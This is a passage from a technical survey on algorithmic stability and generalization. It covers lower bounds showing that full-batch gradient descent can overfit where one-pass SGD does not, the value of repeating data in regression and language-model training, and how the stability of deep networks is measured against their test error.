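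Suppose the running example has 5,000 bad coordinates. After 10,000 steps, all of them are at about −0.01, and the training error is still practically zero. A fresh example switches on about half of them, so the test error is about 0.01 × √2,500 = 0.5. One-pass SGD avoids this because a coordinate it has lowered is on in the next example with probability 1/2, in which case the penalty raises it again.

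The subgradient on each example may depend only on that example and the current model. If it could depend on the whole training set, the linear term would be unnecessary, and Amir and colleagues note that even SGD would then fail.

In their theorem, GD has an excess risk of at least order η√T + 1/(ηT), up to a constant cap. The first term matches the leading term in the stability bound. But the number of parameters must be of order T·2ⁿ, because a coordinate is bad with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. For 10,000 examples, the parameter count has more than 3,000 digits.

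### The same rate with fewer parameters

Schliserman and colleagues obtained the same rate with order nT + n² parameters, which is quadratic in n when T = n. They used the nearly perpendicular directions described earlier for one-pass SGD. The first GD step stores the entire training set in the model, and later gradients use this record to find a direction that overfits. The losses are again differentiable, but the theorem as stated applies only to runs of more than about ten million steps.

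Livni then reduced the dimension to order n + T^(1/3). The lower bound on excess risk is of order

min{d/n, 1} · min{η√T, 1}

for T up to order d³. It also describes what happens with fewer parameters than examples. For η = 1/√T and T up to n^1.5, the worst-case excess risk is of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.1. An upper bound by Carmon, Yehudayoff and Livni shows that no method that minimises training error to the same accuracy can do worse, so in this range GD has no advantage over an arbitrary choice among such models.

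The constant in front of Livni's bound is 1/139,264, so the theorem is useful for the rate of the error but not for its size in practice. For long runs in low dimension, the proof uses the same staircase idea as the proof for 34 or more passes of SGD, and it may need the same correction. The two earlier constructions don't use that idea, so the rate η√T holds either way when the dimension is high enough.

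As Vansover-Hager and colleagues point out, multi-pass SGD needs a full pass to record what GD records in one step.

### Training slowly enough to be stable

GD can avoid this overfitting by taking many very small steps. With T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), the running example has 100 million steps of size 0.000001. Then

- η√T = 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01,
- 1/(ηT) = 1/100 = 0.01,
- ηT/n = 100/10,000 = 0.01.

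All three terms in the upper bound on excess risk are now of the optimal order 1/√n. With L = R = 1 and the constants from Bassily and colleagues, the bound is 0.085, and dividing the step size by four lowers it to 0.04. Here stability explains low test error, because the proof only adds the stability bound to a bound on training error.

A shorter run can't achieve this rate in high dimension. As for multi-pass SGD, the best step size is T^(−3/4), with a worst-case excess risk of order T^(−1/4). The table leaves out constants and counts every gradient on a single example:

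| Method | Steps | Step size | Worst-case excess risk | Single-example gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one pass | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁴ |
| SGD, 10,000 passes | 10⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10⁸ |
| GD | 10⁴ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10⁸ |
| GD | 10⁶ | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 10¹⁰ |
| GD | 10⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10¹² |

GD needs n³ gradients to match what one-pass SGD achieves with n. For n = 10,000, at a million gradients per second, SGD would finish in a hundredth of a second and GD in more than eleven days.

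Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² doesn't speed this up. For λ = 0.01, the exact minimiser of the penalised training error has low test error, but GD has to get extremely close to that minimiser before its own test error is low. Amir and colleagues prove that with the usual step sizes for penalised losses, the excess risk after T steps can be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. With λ = 0.01, the penalised training error is within order 0.01 of its minimum after 10,000 steps, yet the excess risk can still be a constant. Reducing the excess risk to order 0.01 takes 100 million steps, as it does without the penalty.

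*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the lower bound to every method that uses the data only through the average loss and gradient over the training set. On some problem, again of exponential dimension, any such method needs at least order n² steps to reach an excess risk of order 1/√n. Momentum, adaptive step sizes and other penalties don't change this. Adding random noise independent of the data doesn't either, so SGD's advantage can't come just from being a noisy version of GD.

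### A problem on which every near-exact fit fails

The lower bounds so far depend on the path GD takes, because in those problems some minimisers of training error have high test error and others, often including the starting point, have low test error. Burla and Livni construct a problem with 6n parameters on which, with probability at least one half, every model whose training error is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has constant excess risk. This answers a question Feldman posed in 2016. The earlier example with a unique, bad minimiser needed exponentially many parameters, and even models with training error exponentially close to the minimum could have low test error.

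The new problem has 2n possible examples, all equally likely. An error-correcting code turns each sequence of 2n plus and minus signs into a longer codeword, and any two codewords differ in at least a fixed fraction of places. The loss on example i is the model's highest score on any codeword whose original sequence has a plus at position i, or a threshold if no score exceeds it.

If there are four possible examples and the training set contains examples 1 and 3, the sequence − + − + marks the training examples with a minus. Its codeword counts towards the loss only on examples 2 and 4, so the model can move towards it without raising the training error. With many examples, about 61% of fresh draws are examples that are not in the training set, and the model has a high loss on all of them.

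So far, w = 0 still minimises training error and has low test error. Adding a random linear term to each loss won't make the average slope point towards the bad codeword, because uniform convergence holds for linear losses. The average slope is close to its expected value in every candidate direction at once, so it can't systematically point towards a codeword that depends on the training set.

Burla and Livni instead give the model a second group of parameters, the *message*, which records the examples in the training set. A further term in the loss links the message to the codewords:

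max over v of ( a⟨v, message⟩ − b⟨codeword of v, code part⟩ ),

where v runs over all sign sequences, a and b are small positive constants, and the code part is the rest of the model. The message determines which v attains the maximum, here − + − +. To lower this term, the minimiser moves the code part towards the codeword of that sequence. The term is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. A little curvature makes the minimiser unique and keeps every near-minimiser close to it.

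This failure is proven only for models whose training error is extremely close to the minimum. In the running example, n^(−3/2) is 0.000001, and the constants in the proof bring the threshold below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. On every problem, some model with training error within order 1/√n of the minimum has low test error, for example the minimiser of a penalised training error. It is not known whether there is a problem on which all models of some intermediate accuracy fail.

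### Very long training

The result also applies to GD with step sizes small enough to keep η√T low. GD's training error approaches its minimum at rate 1/(ηT), so once ηT reaches order n^1.5, GD is one of the near-exact minimisers that have bad test error. The best previous lower bound on a bounded domain required ηT to exceed 2^(2n).

For shorter training, Burla and Livni follow the path of GD directly and prove an excess risk of order √(ηT/n^1.5) once ηT exceeds √n. The corresponding term in the upper bound is ηT/n. If η√T stays at 0.01, the two compare as follows, without constants:

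| ηT | Steps | Lower bound √(ηT/n^1.5) | Upper term ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁶ | 1 | vacuous |

The gap is largest at ηT = n, where it is a factor of n^(1/4), or 10 here. The lower bound's constant is below 0.0008, so the proved risks are far smaller than the values in the table. The proof also uses a different problem for each value of ηT, so the column doesn't show how test error rises during a single run.

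Livni asked whether GD can still have low test error, regardless of dimension, when ηT/n is of constant order. The new bound rules this out once ηT reaches order n^1.5, but the question is still open for ηT between n and n^1.5. At ηT = n, two runs on neighbouring training sets can end a constant distance apart, but the best proven lower bound on the excess risk is of order n^(−1/4), which shrinks as n grows. If this bound is close to the true excess risk, then GD, too, is unstable but has low test error at some training lengths.

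### The same instability with a different training error

After n steps with step size η = 1/√n, one-pass SGD and full-batch GD both have worst-case uniform stability of constant order. SGD's excess risk is still at most of order 1/√n, while GD's can be constant. So the size of the instability doesn't determine the test error, even for two algorithms with the same step size and number of steps.

Training error accounts for the difference. Besides the gap and the optimisation error, excess risk includes only the difference between the minimum training error and F(w⋆), which lies between −4LD/√n and 0 in expectation. For the average of the GD models, the optimisation error is at most R²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 on every training set. In the running example, this is 0.01, and 4LD/√n is 0.08, so

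gap − 0.08 ≤ excess risk ≤ gap + 0.01

in expectation. The expected gap equals on-average stability, so for GD a large positive value of that measure does mean high test error, and a small one rules it out. One-pass SGD can have a gap of −0.23 and an optimisation error of 0.23, which cancel almost exactly and leave the test error near its minimum.

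## When repeating the data lowers test error

Stability bounds for SGD grow, or at best stay level, as training gets longer, but on many problems test error falls over the same passes. A small regression problem shows that stability itself, not just the bound on it, can get worse while test error falls.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each example contains exactly one of them, chosen at random. The label is always 1. The model has one parameter per feature, starting at 0, and the loss on an example with feature i is ½(w_i − 1)². Each time SGD uses such an example, it multiplies the error 1 − w_i by 1 − η. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 training examples, the expected values are:

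| Passes | Training error | Test error | Gap | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Every pass lowers test error, but it also widens the gap between training and test error and raises the uniform stability parameter, which eventually reaches the full range of the loss. If only one training example has a particular feature, then the more SGD has learned from that example, the more the model loses when another example replaces it.

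In this problem, a step size of 1 would reach the final result in a single pass. One pass is no longer enough when features differ in scale, because the largest features limit the step size and the smaller ones then need many passes.

### What K passes are worth in new examples

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of repetition by the *effective reuse rate*, E(K, n) = n′/n. Here n′ is the smallest number of new examples with which one pass matches the test error of K passes over n examples, using the best constant step size in each case. A rate of K means repeated examples are as good as new ones.

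They study linear regression with d inputs, squared loss and labels with noise of variance σ². The matrix H = E[xxᵀ] has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d > 0, which measure how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. SGD reshuffles the data before each pass and returns its last model. For large n, the excess risk is approximately

- σ² tr(H)/(8λ_d) · log(Kn)/(Kn) if K is much smaller than log n,
- σ²d/(2n) if K is much larger than log n.

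The reuse rate is therefore close to K at first and levels off at log n · tr(H)/(4λ_d d).

In the proof, the step size η trades off two errors. The initial error in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_d, shrinks like exp(−2λ_dηKn), while label noise adds about ησ²tr(H)/4. The best step size is about log(Kn)/(2λ_dKn). With more passes, SGD can take smaller steps and still remove the initial error, so label noise adds less. More passes can't reduce the limit σ²d/(2n), which is the error of the exact least-squares fit.

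If the domain is bounded, so that the loss is L-Lipschitz, the stability bound for smooth losses, 2L²ηT/n, equals L² log(Kn)/(λ_d n) at this step size. With 10,000 examples, going from one pass to ten raises the bound by 25%, although the excess risk falls.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the reuse rate levels off at (log n)/4, which is 2.3 for 10,000 examples and 3.5 for a million. If the average eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the limit is 100 times higher. In simulations with 100 inputs and 3 to 20 passes, the reuse rate rose roughly in proportion to log n and then flattened near K, the number of passes.

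The theorem requires that K grow no faster than n^0.1, which matters for its second case. Leaving out constants, n^0.1 exceeds log n only for n above about 3 × 10¹⁵. Yan and colleagues chose the exponent for convenience and say it may not be tight. They also point out that the log n factor comes from using a constant step size.

### Rare and weak features

The dependence on dataset size is more robust in their second model, which has no label noise. As in the opening example, each input contains one feature, but feature i now occurs with probability proportional to i^(−(a−b)) and has squared scale i^(−b). A decaying step size would only slow learning in this model.

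Extra passes help until SGD has learned the features that the training set contains. In Kn steps, SGD learns roughly the first (Kn)^(1/a) features, and the training set contains roughly the first n^(1/(a−b)). These numbers are equal when K is of order n^(b/(a−b)). For a = 4.5, b = 1 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants, one pass learns about 8 of the 14 features in the data, and learning all 14 takes about 14 passes. With a million examples, learning all the features in the data takes about 52 passes. In simulations with these values of a and b, the reuse rate levelled off at a value proportional to n^0.279, close to the predicted exponent of 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

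The curvature of the test error doesn't determine how often data can be reused. Yan and colleagues also analyse a version in which the eigenvalues of H again fall as i^(−a), but the feature scales fall only logarithmically. The reuse rate then levels off at a power of log n instead of a power of n.

### When one pass is far from the best rate

A regression problem is badly conditioned if κ = λ₁/λ_d is large. For step sizes η_t = η₀/(1 + bt^α), with α between ½ and 1, the excess risk after one pass is at least of order κσ²d/n. With infinitely many passes, it can approach σ²d/(2n), the best rate available to any method. If κ is 1,000, one pass therefore needs on the order of 1,000 times as many examples to reach the same excess risk.

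To make progress in the weakest direction within n steps, SGD must use a step size of about 1/(λ_d n) late in training. Steps of that size leave noise of order σ²λ₁/(λ_d n) in the strongest directions. Repeating the data allows more steps, so SGD can use smaller ones that leave less noise.

This comparison covers only one family of step-size schedules and the last model, so it doesn't show that one pass is always so inefficient. Ge and colleagues (2019), whose proof supplies the one-pass lower bound, also showed that a geometrically decaying step size is nearly optimal for least squares. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018) provide stronger evidence for repetition. They found that averaged one-pass SGD is optimal on a class of easy regression problems but that harder ones require several passes.

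The limit of infinitely many passes is also far from practice. The proof uses step sizes proportional to 1/(1 + t), so the squared error in the weakest direction shrinks no faster than about T^(−2/d). With d = 100 input dimensions, reducing it to order 1/n would take about n⁵⁰ steps. A schedule better matched to λ_d should be much faster, but Yan and colleagues leave open how the reuse rate approaches its limit when step sizes decay.

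### Targets that one pass can't find

In regression, new examples would work at least as well as repeated ones. On some non-convex problems, however, repetition lets SGD learn from a dataset too small for one-pass SGD to learn anything. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, study labels that depend on the d-dimensional input only through a few projections, plus noise. In the simplest case there is one projection, u = ⟨x, θ⋆⟩, and the model predicts σ(⟨x, θ⟩) for a fixed nonlinear function σ. SGD has begun to learn the target if the *overlap* ⟨θ, θ⋆⟩/d stays away from zero as d grows.

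One example is the label y = sin(u) − 0.607u, where u is standard normal. The coefficient 0.607 is approximately e^(−1/2), the value that makes y and u uncorrelated. The gradient of the squared loss on a new example is linear in y, so on average it does not move a randomly started model towards θ⋆. After any fixed multiple of d new examples, one-pass SGD still has zero overlap with θ⋆ in the limit of large d.

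When SGD reuses an example, its earlier step has already changed the prediction on that example by an amount that depends on y. The new gradient is therefore nonlinear in y and can contain terms such as y³. These terms are correlated with u (the average of u·y³ is about −0.16), which gives SGD a direction to follow.

Fan and Wang prove that this works whenever the label gives information about the average of u, meaning that E[u | y] is not always zero. The result holds for any fixed ratio of n to d and for suitably generic σ. Their SGD draws batches at random, so some examples repeat before n draws. With single-example batches, only about 0.5% of the training set has come up more than once after n/10 draws, but the overlap can already be nonzero, with either sign. Dandi and colleagues (2024), among others, had found similar advantages for more specialised algorithms.

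The result is about overlap rather than test error, and a model with a small overlap may still predict badly. One-pass SGD can also learn such targets if the number of examples grows fast enough relative to d.

### Exact dynamics and their price

The proof relies on an exact description of SGD as n and d grow in proportion. The description uses two random processes, one for a typical parameter and one for the prediction on a typical training example. The prediction jumps whenever SGD draws that example and drifts as SGD trains on the others. A memory term accounts for the effect of earlier steps on the same example. The two processes depend on each other's averages, so one has to solve for them together.

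In the limit, training error follows a deterministic curve, and so does test error if the inputs are Gaussian. The difference between the curves is the generalisation gap at any point in any pass. Unlike a stability bound, the curves can therefore show whether a pass raises or lowers test error. In simulations with 8,000 examples and 10,000 dimensions, SGD followed the predicted curves closely.

The price is a long list of assumptions:

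- The coordinates of the inputs are independent and have equal variance.
- The gradient function has bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes kinks.
- The number of passes stays fixed as n and d grow.
- SGD draws batches at random instead of shuffling the data.

One also has to know the distribution of the target and the noise, and usually has to solve the equations by simulation. Fan and Wang expect the method to extend to other sampling schemes, with more complicated equations, and leave open the behaviour after very long training. The result is exact for one kind of data but, unlike a uniform stability bound, gives no guarantee for other kinds.

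### Repeated text in language models

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that training for up to about four passes over a text corpus was nearly as good as training on new text. Under the law they fitted, further repeats could lose their value but never do harm. Newer experiments show that repeats can do harm and that the useful number of passes depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

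Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes. They compared each run with measured one-pass runs on new text. A token (a word or part of a word) in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, where training tokens include repeats. This is about 4 passes at 5 tokens per parameter and 11 at 300.

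Test loss eventually rises with more passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same amount of unique text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. With the corpus fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Replaying blocks of text consecutively raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with runs that used the same number of repeats in a different order.

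Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the same pattern in models with up to a billion parameters and then tested their fitted law on larger ones. These are four of their runs on 500 million unique tokens, where lower perplexity means better prediction of held-out text:

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
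|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Training the 700-million-parameter model for 10 passes instead of 5 doubled the compute and made its predictions worse. A larger model trained for fewer passes predicted better with the same compute. Regularisation also helps. Raising weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the fitted overfitting penalty by about 70%.

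The two studies seem to disagree about very large compute budgets. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that more compute raises it. Lovelace and colleagues still saw gains at almost eight times that compute. Both findings may be right, because the prediction covers only runs with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, and Lovelace and colleagues' best run used only 0.7.

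Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters on corpora of different sizes. The reuse rate fell below three quarters of K after about 4 passes over 0.2 billion tokens, and after about 6 passes over 2 billion. Since the model size was fixed, the larger corpora also had more tokens per parameter, which fits the pattern in the other experiments.

Repetition can help even more in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of compute, several passes over a smaller set of long worked solutions can beat one pass over a larger set.

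None of these experiments measured algorithmic stability. They show when repetition improves test error, but not how far stability worsened at the same time.

### Why the second pass helps here

Repeating the data can lower test error in the regression problems because one pass leaves some error that more training can remove. In the construction where the second pass greatly raises test error, SGD starts at the best model, so more training cannot improve it.

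The updates also differ from those in the worst-case construction, which uses a kink in the loss to move the model towards a direction that every training example misses. The squared loss has no kinks. In linear regression, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the parameters, so SGD never moves in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. The same is true of the models studied by Fan and Wang if there is no penalty term.

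With noisy labels, regression needs many more examples than inputs, as well as a smooth loss. For Gaussian inputs, the exact least-squares fit has an excess risk of σ²d/(2(n − d − 1)), where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this is about 0.005σ² for 100 inputs but 50σ² for 9,900. In the second case, training all the way to the exact fit would give a very high test error, even though the loss is smooth and convex.

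Yan and colleagues' theorems for noisy labels avoid this by keeping the number of inputs fixed as n grows, whereas the worst-case construction has hundreds of parameters per example. Language models tolerate more passes when they have more unique text per parameter. This looks similar, but no theorem yet connects the two.

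## Deep networks: stability measured and compared with test error

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the bounds for convex losses don't apply to them. An experiment with random labels also shows that many of these networks are not uniformly stable enough for any proof based on uniform stability to explain their test error.

### The random-label argument

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Nothing can predict a fresh random label, so the test error was about 90%.

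The argument against uniform stability has four steps:

1. Uniform stability is a worst case over all training sets, so a training procedure has a single value whether the labels are true or random.
2. That value limits the expected gap between training and test error under every data distribution, including one that pairs real images with random labels.
3. Under that distribution, training error is about 0 and test error is 0.9, so the gap is about 0.9.
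4. For the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, uniform stability is therefore at least about 0.9. The same number applies to the run on true labels.

These are the gaps without data augmentation or weight decay:

| Network | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 0.48 | 0.90 |
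| One hidden layer, fully connected | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The first network's test error on true labels is 14%, but a bound based on uniform stability can't rule out a test error of 90%.

Uniform stability on the 0–1 loss is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, and the random-label experiment shows that averaging over SGD's random choices doesn't help. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who worked on both this experiment and the stability bounds for SGD, accept in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep models generalise.

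### Checking the premises

The first step requires the same training procedure in both runs, and Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture and settings unchanged. The argument doesn't cover AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them with weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels, and about 90% with regularisation.

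Training length matters more. The network takes longer to fit random labels than true ones, though only by a small constant factor, and it starts to fit them only after several passes. The argument therefore applies to runs of a fixed length long enough to fit random labels, and to runs that stop when training error reaches zero. For short runs, it gives a much weaker bound. If the training error on random labels is still 0.8 when training stops, the lower bound on uniform stability is only 0.1.

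The choice of loss could also matter, because stability proofs usually need a Lipschitz loss and the 0–1 loss isn't one. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) point out in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that one can apply the proofs to the cross-entropy loss instead, and that bounding this loss also bounds the classification error. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A misclassified example has p of at most 1/2 and so a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69.

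This doesn't avoid the problem. With ten equally likely random labels, any model has an expected test cross-entropy of at least log 10 ≈ 2.3, while its training cross-entropy can be close to zero. Uniform stability is then at least about 2.3. That translates into an upper bound of about 3.3 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

The argument doesn't affect measures that depend on the data distribution. On-average stability equals the expected gap between training and test error, so for Inception it is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this weaker notion is hard to use in proofs, and later work developed data-dependent notions for that purpose.

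### Nonconvex bounds and small steps

Hardt and colleagues proved a uniform stability bound for smooth nonconvex losses. The random-label argument doesn't contradict it, because the bound is small only when SGD trains very slowly.

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, 10,000 such steps allow growth by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size fall as c/t, where t is the number of steps so far.

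Their proof uses the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD reaches the replaced example. The probability that this happens in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. After that, the growth factors multiply to at most (T/t₀)^(βc). For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

ε_stab ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc),

and the best choice of t₀ makes the bound of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. Full-batch gradient descent uses the replaced example in its first step, so the proof doesn't cover it.

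With n = 10,000, L = 1 and c = 1/2, the bound for β = 2 is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after 100. For β = 20, it is 0.48 after one pass and vacuous after three. The step sizes add up to 4.9 in the first pass but only 2.3 over the next 99, whereas a constant step size of 0.01 adds 100 per pass.

SGD with such small steps can't fit random labels quickly. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 on every misclassified example, labels drawn uniformly at random from ten classes give an expected test loss of at least 0.9. A stability bound of 0.2 then means the expected training loss is still at least 0.7.

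### Training twin networks

Hardt and colleagues also measured stability directly. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on training sets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between the parameters every 100 updates. They used convolutional networks on three image datasets and a recurrent network on text. The distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. It tended to rise and fall with the gap between training and test error, and halving the step size roughly halved that gap. On ImageNet, the paired networks ended much further apart when the replaced example came at the start of each pass instead of the end.

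*On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, an anonymous preprint submitted to NeurIPS in 2020, tests whether stability improves as the training set grows. It trains pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 40 pairs at each of eight training-set sizes from 15,000 to 50,000 images. The two networks in a pair start from the same parameters and train on the same images in the same order, except for one swapped image. The estimate of uniform stability at each size is the largest difference in cross-entropy between the two networks of any pair on any of 10,000 test images.

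The preprint first tries the method on logistic regression for handwritten digits. There the gap, the estimated stability and the parameter distance all shrink at nearly the same rate, slightly faster than 1/n. For the deep networks, the fitted curves change as follows between 15,000 and 50,000 examples:

| Setting | Gap in cross-entropy | Estimated uniform stability |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | −19% | −10% |
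| CIFAR-10, no momentum | −44% | no decrease |
| CIFAR-10, momentum | −34% | −19% |

More data reduces the gap faster than it reduces the estimated instability, so uniform stability doesn't account for the improvement. The true worst case over all possible training sets may be larger than the estimate and may depend on n differently.

Using a single seed also makes this test stricter than Hardt and colleagues' definition, which averages the change in loss over seeds, so that random differences can cancel. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) describes comparing twins with either a shared seed or independent seeds. With independent seeds, the parameter distance between two networks would mostly reflect their different starting points.

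### Why more data doesn't bring the twins closer

Every run in *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning* lasts 100,000 updates. On CIFAR-10, with 128 images per update, training uses the swapped image about 850 times when the training set has 15,000 images and 256 times when it has 50,000. The bound for smooth convex losses would shrink by a factor of 3.3 between those two sizes. The measured parameter distance doesn't shrink enough to explain the smaller generalization gap, and over some ranges it grows.

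The preprint's explanation starts with the step size. In proofs with steps of order 1/t, a larger training set helps because SGD tends to reach the swapped example later, when its steps are smaller. In practice, the step size usually stays constant for at least the first pass, so this advantage disappears. The parameters also get larger with more data. Dividing the distance by their size removes most of the distance's growth but leaves no clear decrease.

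Nonconvexity could also explain the distance, if swapping one image sends the twins to separate low-loss regions. The preprint checks this by measuring accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops sharply between the twins with momentum and slightly without it. On SVHN it doesn't drop at all, so those twins are in the same low-loss region despite being far apart. The SVHN result resembles the convex example for with-replacement SGD, where the parameters move a long way in directions that hardly affect the loss. Nonconvexity therefore can't be the only reason the distance stays large.

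Two 2026 papers measure stability while varying the training procedure instead of the amount of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* compares twin runs on eight standard datasets and finds that the distance between them increases with step size and momentum. *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* measures how much a prediction changes when one training example is left out. For a neural network and logistic regression, the change increases with the amount of noise the method adds.

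### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Valle-Pérez and Louis note that most stability bounds grow with training time, whereas measured test error tends to level off. Sometimes test error falls, rises and falls again within a single run, a pattern called *epoch-wise double descent*. Nakkiran and colleagues reported this pattern for various tasks and architectures and found that label noise makes it stronger.

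Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed their set-up with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, giving 30% of the training images a wrong label. A seven-layer network went through three phases:

| Passes | What the network fits | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | correctly labelled images | falls |
| 100–7,000 | wrongly labelled images as well | rises |
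| 7,000–100,000 | nearly all training labels | falls again |

Smaller networks behaved differently, even over a million passes. A five-layer network's test loss never rose, and a three-layer network's rose and did not fall again.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for double descent. In linear models, it can occur because SGD learns some features faster than others, and in convolutional networks it may occur because layers learn at different speeds. Kubo and colleagues found that correctly and wrongly labelled images produce increasingly different signals in the later layers. This separation can't be sufficient to cause a second descent, because the signals separated about as much in the five-layer network, which didn't have one. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports that a network's preference for shape over texture changes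 in step with its test error.

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found the pattern in classifiers trained on 7 million collision events with unbalanced classes, but not in the same models trained on 800,000 events with balanced classes. The datasets also differ in size, so class balance may not be the only cause.

A stability bound that adds a positive amount at every step can't fall during a second descent, but stability itself can improve late in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, only the training labels are noisy. Let e be the error rate on correctly labelled test images. If wrong labels are equally likely to be any of the other nine classes, the error rate on fresh images with the same label noise is 0.3 + 2e/3. Once the network fits every training label, its training error is zero, so this rate equals the generalization gap and hence the on-average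 stability on the 0–1 loss. If e then falls during the second descent, the network becomes more stable.

However, the gap can't go below 0.3 as long as the network fits all the noisy labels. When e = 0, no classifier could do better, but replacing one training example still changes the error on that example by 0.3 on average. So a deep network can have the lowest possible test error and still be unstable, even by a measure that depends on the data.

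### A bound for homogeneous networks

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a stability bound that allows larger steps than c/t, but they exclude networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. A network is *H-homogeneous* if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^H. An example is a network with H layers, ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and no bias terms. An H-homogeneous network can have more than H layers if the earlier layers are normalised.

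In classification with two labels, −1 and +1, only the sign of the output matters, so rescaling the parameters w doesn't change any prediction. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the loss at w/‖w‖. A step of size η changes w/‖w‖ as much as an effective step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would if w had length 1. With their loss, max(0, −y × output), ‖w‖ shrinks during training. For H = 3, SGD can then use steps of order 1/√t while the effective steps shrink like 1/t, as the earlier proof requires. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t led to faster training and higher accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

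The length shrinks fast enough only if the training loss stays above half the lowest possible test loss, which must itself be positive. The theorem therefore doesn't cover runs that fit random labels, so the random-label argument doesn't apply to it. Ma and colleagues defend the condition by showing that it is necessary, since a lower training loss would leave a gap between training and test loss that doesn't shrink with n.

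The other assumptions are as follows:

- H is greater than 2, and SGD samples with replacement.
- The loss is bounded and Lipschitz for parameters of length 1.
- The gradient of the loss is within γ of the gradient of a smooth function.

The second assumption partly answers an objection in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) that stability proofs need global Lipschitz constants, which are not available for nonconvex losses. Ma and colleagues also have a version without the Lipschitz assumption.

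The third assumption allows for the kinks of ReLU, but γ has to approach zero as n grows. If γ stays constant, the theorem guarantees a vanishing gap only for runs much shorter than one pass. Smooth activations such as max(0, x)² make γ = 0 possible.

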